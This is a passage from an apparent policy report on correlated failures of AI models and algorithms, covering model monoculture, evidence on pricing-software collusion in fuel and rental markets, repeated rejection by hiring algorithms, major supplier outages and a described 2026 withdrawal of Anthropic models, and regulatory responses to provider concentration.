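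Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration, and 0.55 is not a measurement of any real model. The capital figures also leave out irreversible losses, which they argue an operator must prevent rather than insure against. More importantly for a rule on providers, the calculation compares only the two extremes. A fleet spread over several providers would need between $153 and $782 in capital per agent, depending on how often the providers' models fail together. Such a rule would therefore save less than the fivefold difference suggests.

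### Making models err differently

If using different providers does not reliably produce models that fail differently, variety has to come from the models' training data, their training methods, or the information they receive in use.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that models for yes-or-no decisions make independent mistakes if they are trained on independent datasets. Three banks that train their models this way will rarely all reject the same good applicant. If they train on the same dataset, all three may do so as often as one bank would alone.

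The reason is that a dataset can include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a dataset of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of its members. Every model trained on that dataset may then reject the group's qualified members, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. In general, reducing the risk of a shared failure to *γ* can require about log(1/*γ*) times as much data. That is a tolerable increase, since each additional 1,000 people in this example cuts the risk by almost two-thirds. But training a new model on the same records does not reduce this risk. Retraining with a different random starting point helps only when the mistake came from chance in the training process rather than from the data.

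A developer with a fixed amount of data can train one model on all of it or several models that each learn from less. Cohen and colleagues point to an idealised setting in which two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better guarantee against shared errors than one model trained on all of it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a similar choice over repeated rounds of training, motivated by the growing amount of AI-written text that later models train on. They divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then retrained the copies ten times on their pooled output.

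The single model predicted real text best at first but deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. The group of 16 started worst but improved over time, and with a larger type of model it did best overall. Mixing in 10% real text at each round slowed the deterioration, especially for the single model, without removing the long-run advantage of variety. Variety may not explain all of that advantage, because each model in a larger group also trained on less text, which limits the damage once that text has become poor. The models were thousands of times smaller than today's commercial ones.

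Developers could also vary their training methods. Bone and colleagues suggest that they write their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections. In the one model family whose intermediate versions the researchers could examine, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing qualified candidates, so a developer who changed it to make a model less like others might reduce accuracy as well as bias.

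It may be cheaper to choose carefully among existing models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them like computer files, since two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose texts differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones. A regulator could use this method without access to a model's internals or training data.

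Adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases, so the vote often confirmed the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' job market, employers made the best hires when they used the newest model from each company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. A more varied group can still do better than one with higher average accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group from several model families, averaging 72% accuracy, correctly answered a question that a group averaging 81% got wrong, because almost all the GPT models in the stronger group made the same mistake.

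Giving models different information avoids some of the disadvantage of using different models, because every deployer can keep the best one. Traders whose agents read different news services would be less exposed to one misleading commentary, as long as the services did not copy one another. But a deployer that pays for a second source or accepts a weaker model bears the full burden, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, and it is the main reason to think that variety would need a rule. The measurements suggest that such a rule should limit how often models fail together on the task concerned, since counting providers would miss most of the overlap in failures.

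## Observed harms from deployed pricing and hiring algorithms

Field data suggest that emergent harms already occur. Margins at German petrol stations rose after local competitors had all adopted pricing software. Landlords using the same software appear to have charged more than independent competitors would have. One vendor's hiring models rejected some people for every job they applied for. The evidence that structure caused the harm is strongest for petrol, though each study leaves room for other explanations.

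### Petrol stations with pricing software

German petrol stations resemble the two shops. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Apps pass the prices on to drivers, and rival stations can read them too. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and its developers say that most of their customers let it set prices without human intervention.

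Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of every German petrol station from 2016 to 2018 to study how pricing software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. Nobody publishes a list of stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred it from three measures: how often a station changed its price each day, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, a statistical test found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming available.

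Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when a new manager arrives or the local market changes. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If a brand's head office pays for the software, a station may adopt it for reasons unrelated to its own circumstances. This method would not remove the effects of other changes the brand made at the same time.

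Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Where two stations shared a postcode, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did. Average prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. If the software had only improved predictions of demand or wholesale costs, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so these comparisons suggest that it weakened competition.

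Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each station had become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station had also become less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This fits the theory that sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and the delay suggests that the software needed time to learn. But the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair.

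The journal version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) extends the result to places with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted the software. One station without it was apparently enough to keep margins down, but nobody has tested whether a regulator could get the same result by ordering one station to stop using the software.

### How well the fuel result holds up

The estimated size of the effect has changed between versions. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28% when both stations adopted. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the final version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* and reported a rise of almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. By then the team identified adopters by four behaviours, including how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil prices and local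 weather. The share of stations that counted as adopters had fallen to about 20%, and the average margin increase across adopters had risen from 9% to 15%. The main result held despite this large change in which stations counted as adopters, which is reassuring.

All the versions still infer software use from pricing behaviour. A manager who began checking prices every hour because the station across the road had bought software might be misclassified as an adopter. Some pairs in which "both adopted" could then be stations that had started watching each other closely, which might raise margins even if a person set one station's prices.

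Swedish data avoid this problem because the fuel companies had to tell the competition authority which stations used which software and when. *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg 2024), a report for that authority, examined prices from January 2021 to August 2023. The few stations that switched to AI pricing changed their prices much more often, by smaller amounts, and earned somewhat lower margins than comparable stations. An English version, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025), adds that these stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

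The Swedish result is consistent with the German one. All the Swedish AI stations belonged to one chain, and there were so few of them that they probably competed mostly with stations that did not use AI. In Germany, margins did not rise in that situation either. The Swedish stations also adopted AI only in 2022, which left little time for a delayed effect to appear. But the German finding still lacks independent confirmation from another fuel market, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat elsewhere as disputed.

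Clark and Ershov explain that the data do not show whether the German stations were using the same software. Two separate programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or one vendor's program may have set both prices. A rule requiring competitors to use different vendors could help only in the second case. In Sweden, three of the four large chains used simpler software that follows fixed rules, and Friberg found only small differences in pricing between pairs of stations with the same vendor and pairs with different ones. This is weak evidence against requiring different vendors, because fixed-rule software cannot learn and the chains had adopted it before the data began.

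It would be hard to blame any of the German stations. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law in most countries, and the research team knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms. When a station bought the software, it could not have known whether the effect would be harmful, because that depended on its rivals' choices.

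Sellers can also follow one another's prices without software that learns. *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024) describes how Sweden's largest fuel companies published recommended prices on their websites. When Circle K changed its prices, Preem and OKQ8 usually followed within an hour. The Swedish Competition Authority investigated, and the three companies agreed to stop publishing recommended prices for private customers. The authority closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Its ordinary conduct investigation changed the information available to sellers, much as the RealPage settlement did.

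### Separating better pricing from coordination in rents

Pricing software can raise rents without weakening competition. A landlord who learns early that demand is growing will charge more than one who relies on last year's prices. To show that the software leads landlords to coordinate, researchers need to find an effect that better information alone would not produce.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied annual rents and occupancy at US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They searched archived conference websites, press releases and social media to find out when each management company adopted pricing software and which program it used. Until 2017, the two main programs were RealPage's YieldStar and a rival called Lease Rent Options (LRO). By 2019, about a quarter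 of the buildings used pricing software, as did all of the 20 largest management companies.

Better-informed pricing and coordination lead to different predictions, which the table compares with the results.

| Comparison | If software only improves information | If users coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
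| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Users have higher rents and emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Areas where more buildings use the same program | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents rise and occupancy falls | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

The recession result shows that the software had a benefit. From 2008 to 2010, its users cut rents sooner than their neighbours did and filled more apartments. The boom result fits both explanations. The comparison between areas points to coordination, but higher running costs in the areas where the software was popular could produce the same pattern.

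To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. This reveals how much a landlord would gain by coordinating. Suppose a building has *q* tenants and loses *d* of them for each extra dollar of monthly rent. Let *m* be the markup, the rent minus the monthly cost of supplying an apartment. One more dollar of rent brings in *q* from existing tenants and loses *d* × *m* from those who leave, so an independent landlord does best when:

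*m* = *q*/*d*

Now suppose that a share *s* of the departing tenants would move to other buildings that use the same program and have the same markup. Landlords who maximise their joint profit do not count those tenants as lost, so their best markup is:

*m* = *q*/[*d*(1 − *s*)]

A landlord who sets rent independently, has 100 tenants and loses one for every $4 of extra rent would charge a markup of $400. If 6% of the tenants who leave would move to a building that uses the same pricing program, the markup would be about $426 if the program set rents jointly for both buildings.

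Researchers cannot observe markups directly, but they can subtract each predicted markup from the actual rent to get an implied cost. They then test whether the implied costs change with something that should affect markups but not costs. For example, a new building across the street pushes down a landlord's markup without making the landlord's boilers more expensive to run. If the implied cost seems to change whenever a competitor opens, the model's predicted markup is probably wrong.

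In tests of this kind, joint profit-making explained rents before 2017 better than independent pricing did, both among YieldStar's users and among LRO's users. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. This is the closest that field data come to showing that sharing a vendor matters, because landlords with different vendors seem to have competed more normally.

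The paper estimates that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the software by 2023, and the paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion. The $25 is the difference between two calculated markups, not a measured change in rent, and it comes from ten cities. The test only shows which of two explanations fits better, and both could be wrong.

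A simpler comparison gives a much larger but less believable estimate. In *Investigation of Alleged 'Algorithmic Collusion' In Rental Housing*, Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025) matched 5,089 buildings linked to RealPage with similar buildings that were not. Monthly rent in the linked buildings was $0.23 higher per square foot, or $207 for a 900-square-foot apartment. The matching accounted for location, size, age and occupancy but not for amenities, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings using the software had more luxury amenities. Much of the $207 may therefore be due to better amenities.

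Rent data alone cannot identify a wrongdoer. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, so they could not tell how the coordination arose or whether it was legal. They suggest that a positive result from a test like theirs could help justify a fuller investigation. Enforcers in this case did find documents and data-sharing practices on which to base an accusation, so someone may still be responsible for a harm that is visible only in statistics.

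### Applicants rejected everywhere they applied

The hiring software company pymetrics had applicants play short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then scored applicants on the same traits. Pymetrics marked those who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend", and the employer would probably reject them without a person reading their applications.

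*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.2 million of these results from 2018 to 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant had a single identity number, so the researchers could follow one person across several employers.

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all of them (0.418⁴), and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Total rejection was still more common than independence would produce in a more careful comparison that used the rejection rates of the particular positions people applied to. However, most people in the data applied to only one position.

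Some of this excess may be justified, because ten good interviewers would also reject many of the same unsuited applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the shared rejections were mistakes.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were few obviously weak candidates for the companies to all reject. Real applicants differ much more, so their rejections would probably overlap even if every employer used its own method.

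The reuse of game results is a structural cause that is easier to identify. Pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and used them again for later applications. Someone who played badly because of a headache would have carried that result to other employers for most of a year, even if each employer had a different model. Pymetrics also had 42 models that were each used for positions at more than one company, so an applicant to two positions with the same model would get exactly the same score. Few people applied to such a pair, so the reused game results are a more likely cause of most of the overlap.

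Applying more widely would have reduced the risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom could be scored. At least 52 models recommended each of them, so nobody was unacceptable to all employers. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications, an average of 145 models, and drew from these at random. An applicant needed 25 draws to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. The number of real applications needed could be higher than 25, since one model can serve several positions.

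Each employer saw only its own decision, so none could have noticed this harm from its own records. US discrimination law would not help most of those affected unless their rejections correlated with race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Pymetrics could have let people replay the games sooner, but that would have been a product change rather than a penalty for breaking a rule.

### A responsible party hidden in the averages

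The same records also showed a harm that investigators could trace. US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if one racial group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics also pooled all the applications and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

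Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity at a single job. Suppose an algorithm recommends 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and 50% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for another. If each group applies to both jobs in equal numbers, the pooled ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.91, but the ratio for the first job is only 0.67.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended at these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. These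 counts are probably too low, because most applicants did not report their race.

Each failed test can be traced to a particular model, job and employer. A failure does not prove that anyone broke the law. The employer might show that the model serves a genuine business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. Pymetrics had also tried to remove bias from each model. But a regulator would at least know whom to question, and could do so without reorganising the market for hiring software.

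The data needed to study these harms is hard to get. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. They also want audits to examine each position separately. The official example for New York City's hiring-algorithm law appears to merge data from different employers. A government should check whether the available data is detailed enough to identify a wrongdoer before it concludes that there is none.

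### Why these studies do not test a remedy

Even where structure caused a harm, changing the structure might not remove it. One example comes from the rent data. In December 2017 RealPage bought LRO, and the market went from two main vendors to almost one. If provider concentration by itself raises rents, they should have risen most where the two vendors had divided the market evenly. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. Majidzadeh and colleagues compared cities where the merged company had many users with cities where it had few, and found no consistent effect either.

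The likely reason is that RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate, so landlords still got their prices from two different systems even though one company owned both. Splitting the company again during those years might therefore have changed little, and a regulator who measured concentration by ownership would have measured the wrong thing. The result could have been different if the programs had merged, but these data cannot show that.

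Taking pricing software away from one of two competing German stations might also fail to bring margins back down. The managers would still see each other's prices and could have learned from the software that undercutting is unprofitable. The German researchers observed stations that had adopted the software and stations that never had, but none that gave it up. A ban on rent-setting software could also prevent faster rent cuts like those tenants received during the recession.

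Dividing employers among several vendors would help job applicants only if the vendors' models gave different results for the same people, but in laboratory tests, different providers' models often make the same mistakes. Letting applicants replay Pymetrics' games for each application might help more, though they would have to play 12 or 16 games every time. Pymetrics could have tried this with some applicants and compared their total rejection rate with everyone else's, but the records contain no such trial.

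## Case reports of many users depending on one provider

Several times since 2024, a failure at a single supplier has stopped work at thousands of organisations at once. A second supplier could have helped in most of these cases, but often only if the customer had already been using it. The best-documented failures involve security software and cloud computing, and the closest AI equivalent is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

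### A faulty security update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. The file called for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have accessed and crashed the computer. Because the software loads when Windows starts, many machines crashed again at every restart.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. About 99% of the affected software was running again ten days later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

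Computers running a rival's security software kept working. But organisations could not switch software on a computer that would not start, so a second supplier helped only those that had already divided their machines between two products. Backup computers running the same software crashed too.

The CrowdStrike outage may have had a wrongdoer. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. One mistake did so much damage because CrowdStrike had so many customers, but that does not excuse the mistake.

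### The cloud outages of late 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, keeps a directory of addresses for its database service DynamoDB. Several copies of one program update the directory, so that if one fails, another can take over. On 19 October 2025, a copy that was running slowly replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the directory empty. Each copy did what its designers intended, and the failure came from the interaction between the copies.

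Other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers (InfoQ, 2025). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the database had problems for just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

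The fault was limited to Amazon's Northern Virginia region, so customers with a current copy of their data in another Amazon region could use that copy. Customers therefore needed a second location more than a second provider. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told critics that only a few companies could run such a service worldwide, so Signal had little choice.

Nine days later, a faulty setting disrupted the service that directs web traffic for Microsoft's cloud. The outage lasted more than eight hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox and Alaska Airlines. A company that could move its work between Amazon and Microsoft could have switched to the other provider on both days.

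Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November. A change to database permissions made an internal file too large, and the programs that route traffic crashed when they read it. CyberInsider (2025) reported that the failure affected thousands of sites and services, including X. The main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). A second failure, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

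The November failure also disrupted the ChatGPT and Claude websites, because both used Cloudflare. Someone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to redirect their traffic, so having another supplier ready did not always help.

CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Cloudflare each sent a faulty file or setting to much of their network in a short time. Sending each change to a few machines first would have limited the damage without adding providers. Cloudflare called its repair plan "Fail Small". As a structural remedy based on timing, a regulator could require every large supplier to release changes in stages, though urgent security fixes would then reach some customers later.

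### Two AI models withdrawn for nearly three weeks

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not exclude only foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

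Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company's other models stayed available. The government feared that attackers could bypass the suspended models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the reported method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

The government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again about a week before the general return on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

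Customers lost access because their provider obeyed a government order, so they had no obvious wrongdoer to sue. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, so customers could not easily judge whether it was justified. Even a successful court challenge would probably have come too late to keep a customer's service running in June.

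The practical effect was probably smaller than the political reaction suggested. Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers, according to *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most companies had not yet built it into their products. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites billing data in which Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens a month after its launch.

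Security companies had more to lose, because some were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in software. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

### What customers did in the meantime

No public record shows what most business customers did while the models were unavailable. The closest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, compares each vendor's weekly share of the tokens developers sent.

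| Vendor | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, release and withdrawal | 23–29 June, still withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of the traffic Anthropic lost. But Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second and last of these weeks, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, and was still about a fifth higher than before Fable 5 came out. Many developers may have gone back to one of Anthropic's older models.

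Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it might have won those customers even without the withdrawal. Its gain is smaller than the table suggests, because the post's daily figures for an older GLM model imply that Z.ai had a share of nearly 2% in the first week, not zero.

OpenRouter's users can change models more easily than a company that has built one model into its software. Forrester's analysts warned that models behave differently, so a company has to redesign and test its software before it can rely on a substitute. They advised companies to do this before they need a substitute.

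A second provider could keep ordinary work going, but it offered less protection to customers who needed the most advanced models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two American companies can have independent technical failures and still be subject to the same government. Forrester's analysts added that a European or Chinese provider would bring risks from its own government.

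### Failures that nobody writes about

Reports like these can show that a failure happened, how it spread and what stopped it, but not whether failures would be rarer with more providers, because they contain little information about the days when nothing went wrong. The AWS outage took up about 0.17% of the year for a customer who was affected throughout. A company whose own servers failed for three hours every two months would lose more time, 18 hours a year, without making the news.

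Case reports also tend to miss successful backups. A company that switched to another cloud within minutes has little reason to publish a report, so the published cases make backups look less useful than they are. The most detailed accounts usually come from the supplier that failed. It knows its own systems best, but it has a reason to describe a technical defect rather than a decision such as spending less on testing.

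### How concentrated supply is now

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the French competition authority in Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is each company's market share in per cent. Even if the three companies had equal shares of 28%, *H* would be at least 3 × 28², or 2,352. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if *H* is above 1,800.

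OpenRouter's figures for late June give an index of only about 1,400, with DeepSeek, Anthropic and the Chinese company Xiaomi in the lead. The difference is probably because developers on OpenRouter compare prices and models, while many people use whichever agent comes with their phone or office software. A regulator would therefore need to measure concentration separately for each use.

Cloud computing is concentrated too. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The EU relies on non-EU countries for 70% of its cloud computing, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

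The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated cloud computing under a power that does not require a finding of wrongdoing. It reported in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year and concluded that competition was not working well. It recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under a different law instead of imposing remedies itself.

*AI agents*, by France's Autorité de la concurrence, finds that it is easier to start an AI agent business than to expand one. A newcomer can rent another company's model, but it must then compete with agents already built into phones, browsers and office software. Customers may also stay with an agent because it has stored their history.

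The authority recommended fuller use of existing law, open technical standards, and data portability, which lets users take their data to another agent. It also called for particular attention to large companies' investments in rival agent developers. It did not recommend limits on market share or a requirement to use a second supplier.

The US Justice Department is examining the chipmaker Nvidia's nearly $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). Ten civil society organisations warned that the deal could reduce dependence on a few AI models but increase dependence on one company's chips.

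### What regulators require from suppliers and customers

Banks face the strictest rules about relying on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors inspect critical suppliers directly and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that withholds information, but they cannot force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using a supplier that refuses. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

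The Act also requires banks to prepare exit plans for critical services and to consider the risk of depending on one supplier before signing a contract. It allows but does not require them to use several suppliers.

The UK's similar regime goes further in one respect, because regulators can make binding rules for critical suppliers. But the Treasury must first decide which suppliers are critical, and it had not named any by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

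Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers in every industry move to a rival, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. These rules make switching cheaper, which could change the market's structure without requiring anyone to change supplier.

These measures would have had different effects in the two best-known cases:

| Measure | Does it change structure? | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
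|---|---|---|---|
| Direct oversight of suppliers | No, it supervises conduct | Might have exposed weak testing | Could not have prevented the order |
| Exit plans | No, they prepare customers to switch | Too slow to help that day | Some help if already tested |
| Data portability | Indirectly, by making switching cheaper | No help to a crashed computer | Some help, but a new model needs testing |
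| Second supplier already in use | Yes, it changes the number | Would have kept some computers running | Would have covered ordinary tasks |
| Staged updates for all suppliers | Yes, they change the timing | Would have limited the damage | No effect |

### Whether a few providers are safer than many

One argument for having more providers is that each failure affects fewer users. Suppose 100 hospitals share one supplier, which fails for a day once in ten years. They lose 100 hospital-days of service per decade, all at once. If they divide equally among ten suppliers that are just as reliable and fail independently, they lose the same total, but usually only ten hospitals lose service at a time, and the other 90 can take urgent patients.

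But if the smaller suppliers fail twice as often, the hospitals lose 200 days per decade. In that case, having more providers is safer only if a simultaneous failure is much worse than ten separate ones. The advantage also shrinks if the suppliers fail together, as rival AI models often do. The outage reports show how bad simultaneous failures can be, but they contain almost no evidence about how reliable smaller suppliers would have been.

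The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in 2024 that governments should regulate AI with the tools they use for railways, utilities and other concentrated industries. Their proposals include separating businesses now owned by one company, equal treatment for customers and rivals, and public alternatives to private services. They think concentration can raise prices and endanger innovation, national security and democracy. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

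Regulators may be able to supervise a few large companies more closely than many small ones, and large companies may be able to afford better security. The European supervisors, for example, already have 19 suppliers to inspect. But a large provider is also a more valuable target for attackers, and regulators may hesitate to punish a company that every bank depends on.

Another reply is that more rivals could make the race to develop AI more dangerous. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Disaster becomes more likely as the winner takes fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when skipping precautions affects who wins more than skill does. The model has a single winner and leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product, so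 it fits a race for a decisive breakthrough better than ordinary competition for business.

A third reply concerns recall. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 everywhere in June because it controlled access to the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the following week for anyone to download, so no government order could remove every copy. This protects users from losing access to a useful model, but it would also leave a dangerous one in circulation. However, a government can encourage more providers without encouraging downloadable models, because small companies can also keep their models on servers they control.

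### The request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. A Trump administration official called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking such an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators had tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

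The companies have reason for their legal worry. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September lawsuit accused the four companies of having already agreed illegally to slow down, which could have harmed paying subscribers. If each company fears losing customers by slowing down alone, an agreement could make everyone safer. But it could also protect the leaders' profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the purpose.

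In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work. One antitrust expert cited this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted the agencies to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

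Another respondent preferred that the government regulate AI development in advance. A law that set the same limits for every developer would slow them all without requiring them to agree. It would also cover companies that hadn't joined the agreement, but only those in the government's jurisdiction.

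## Field evidence from fuel-price timing rules and rent-software bans

In 2026 Germany limited when petrol stations may raise their prices, and since 2024 several US cities and states have restricted software that recommends rents. These rules apply to sellers whether or not they did anything wrong before. Petrol margins rose as soon as the German rule began, and the rule was probably part of the reason. Nobody seems to have measured how the rent-software bans affected rents.

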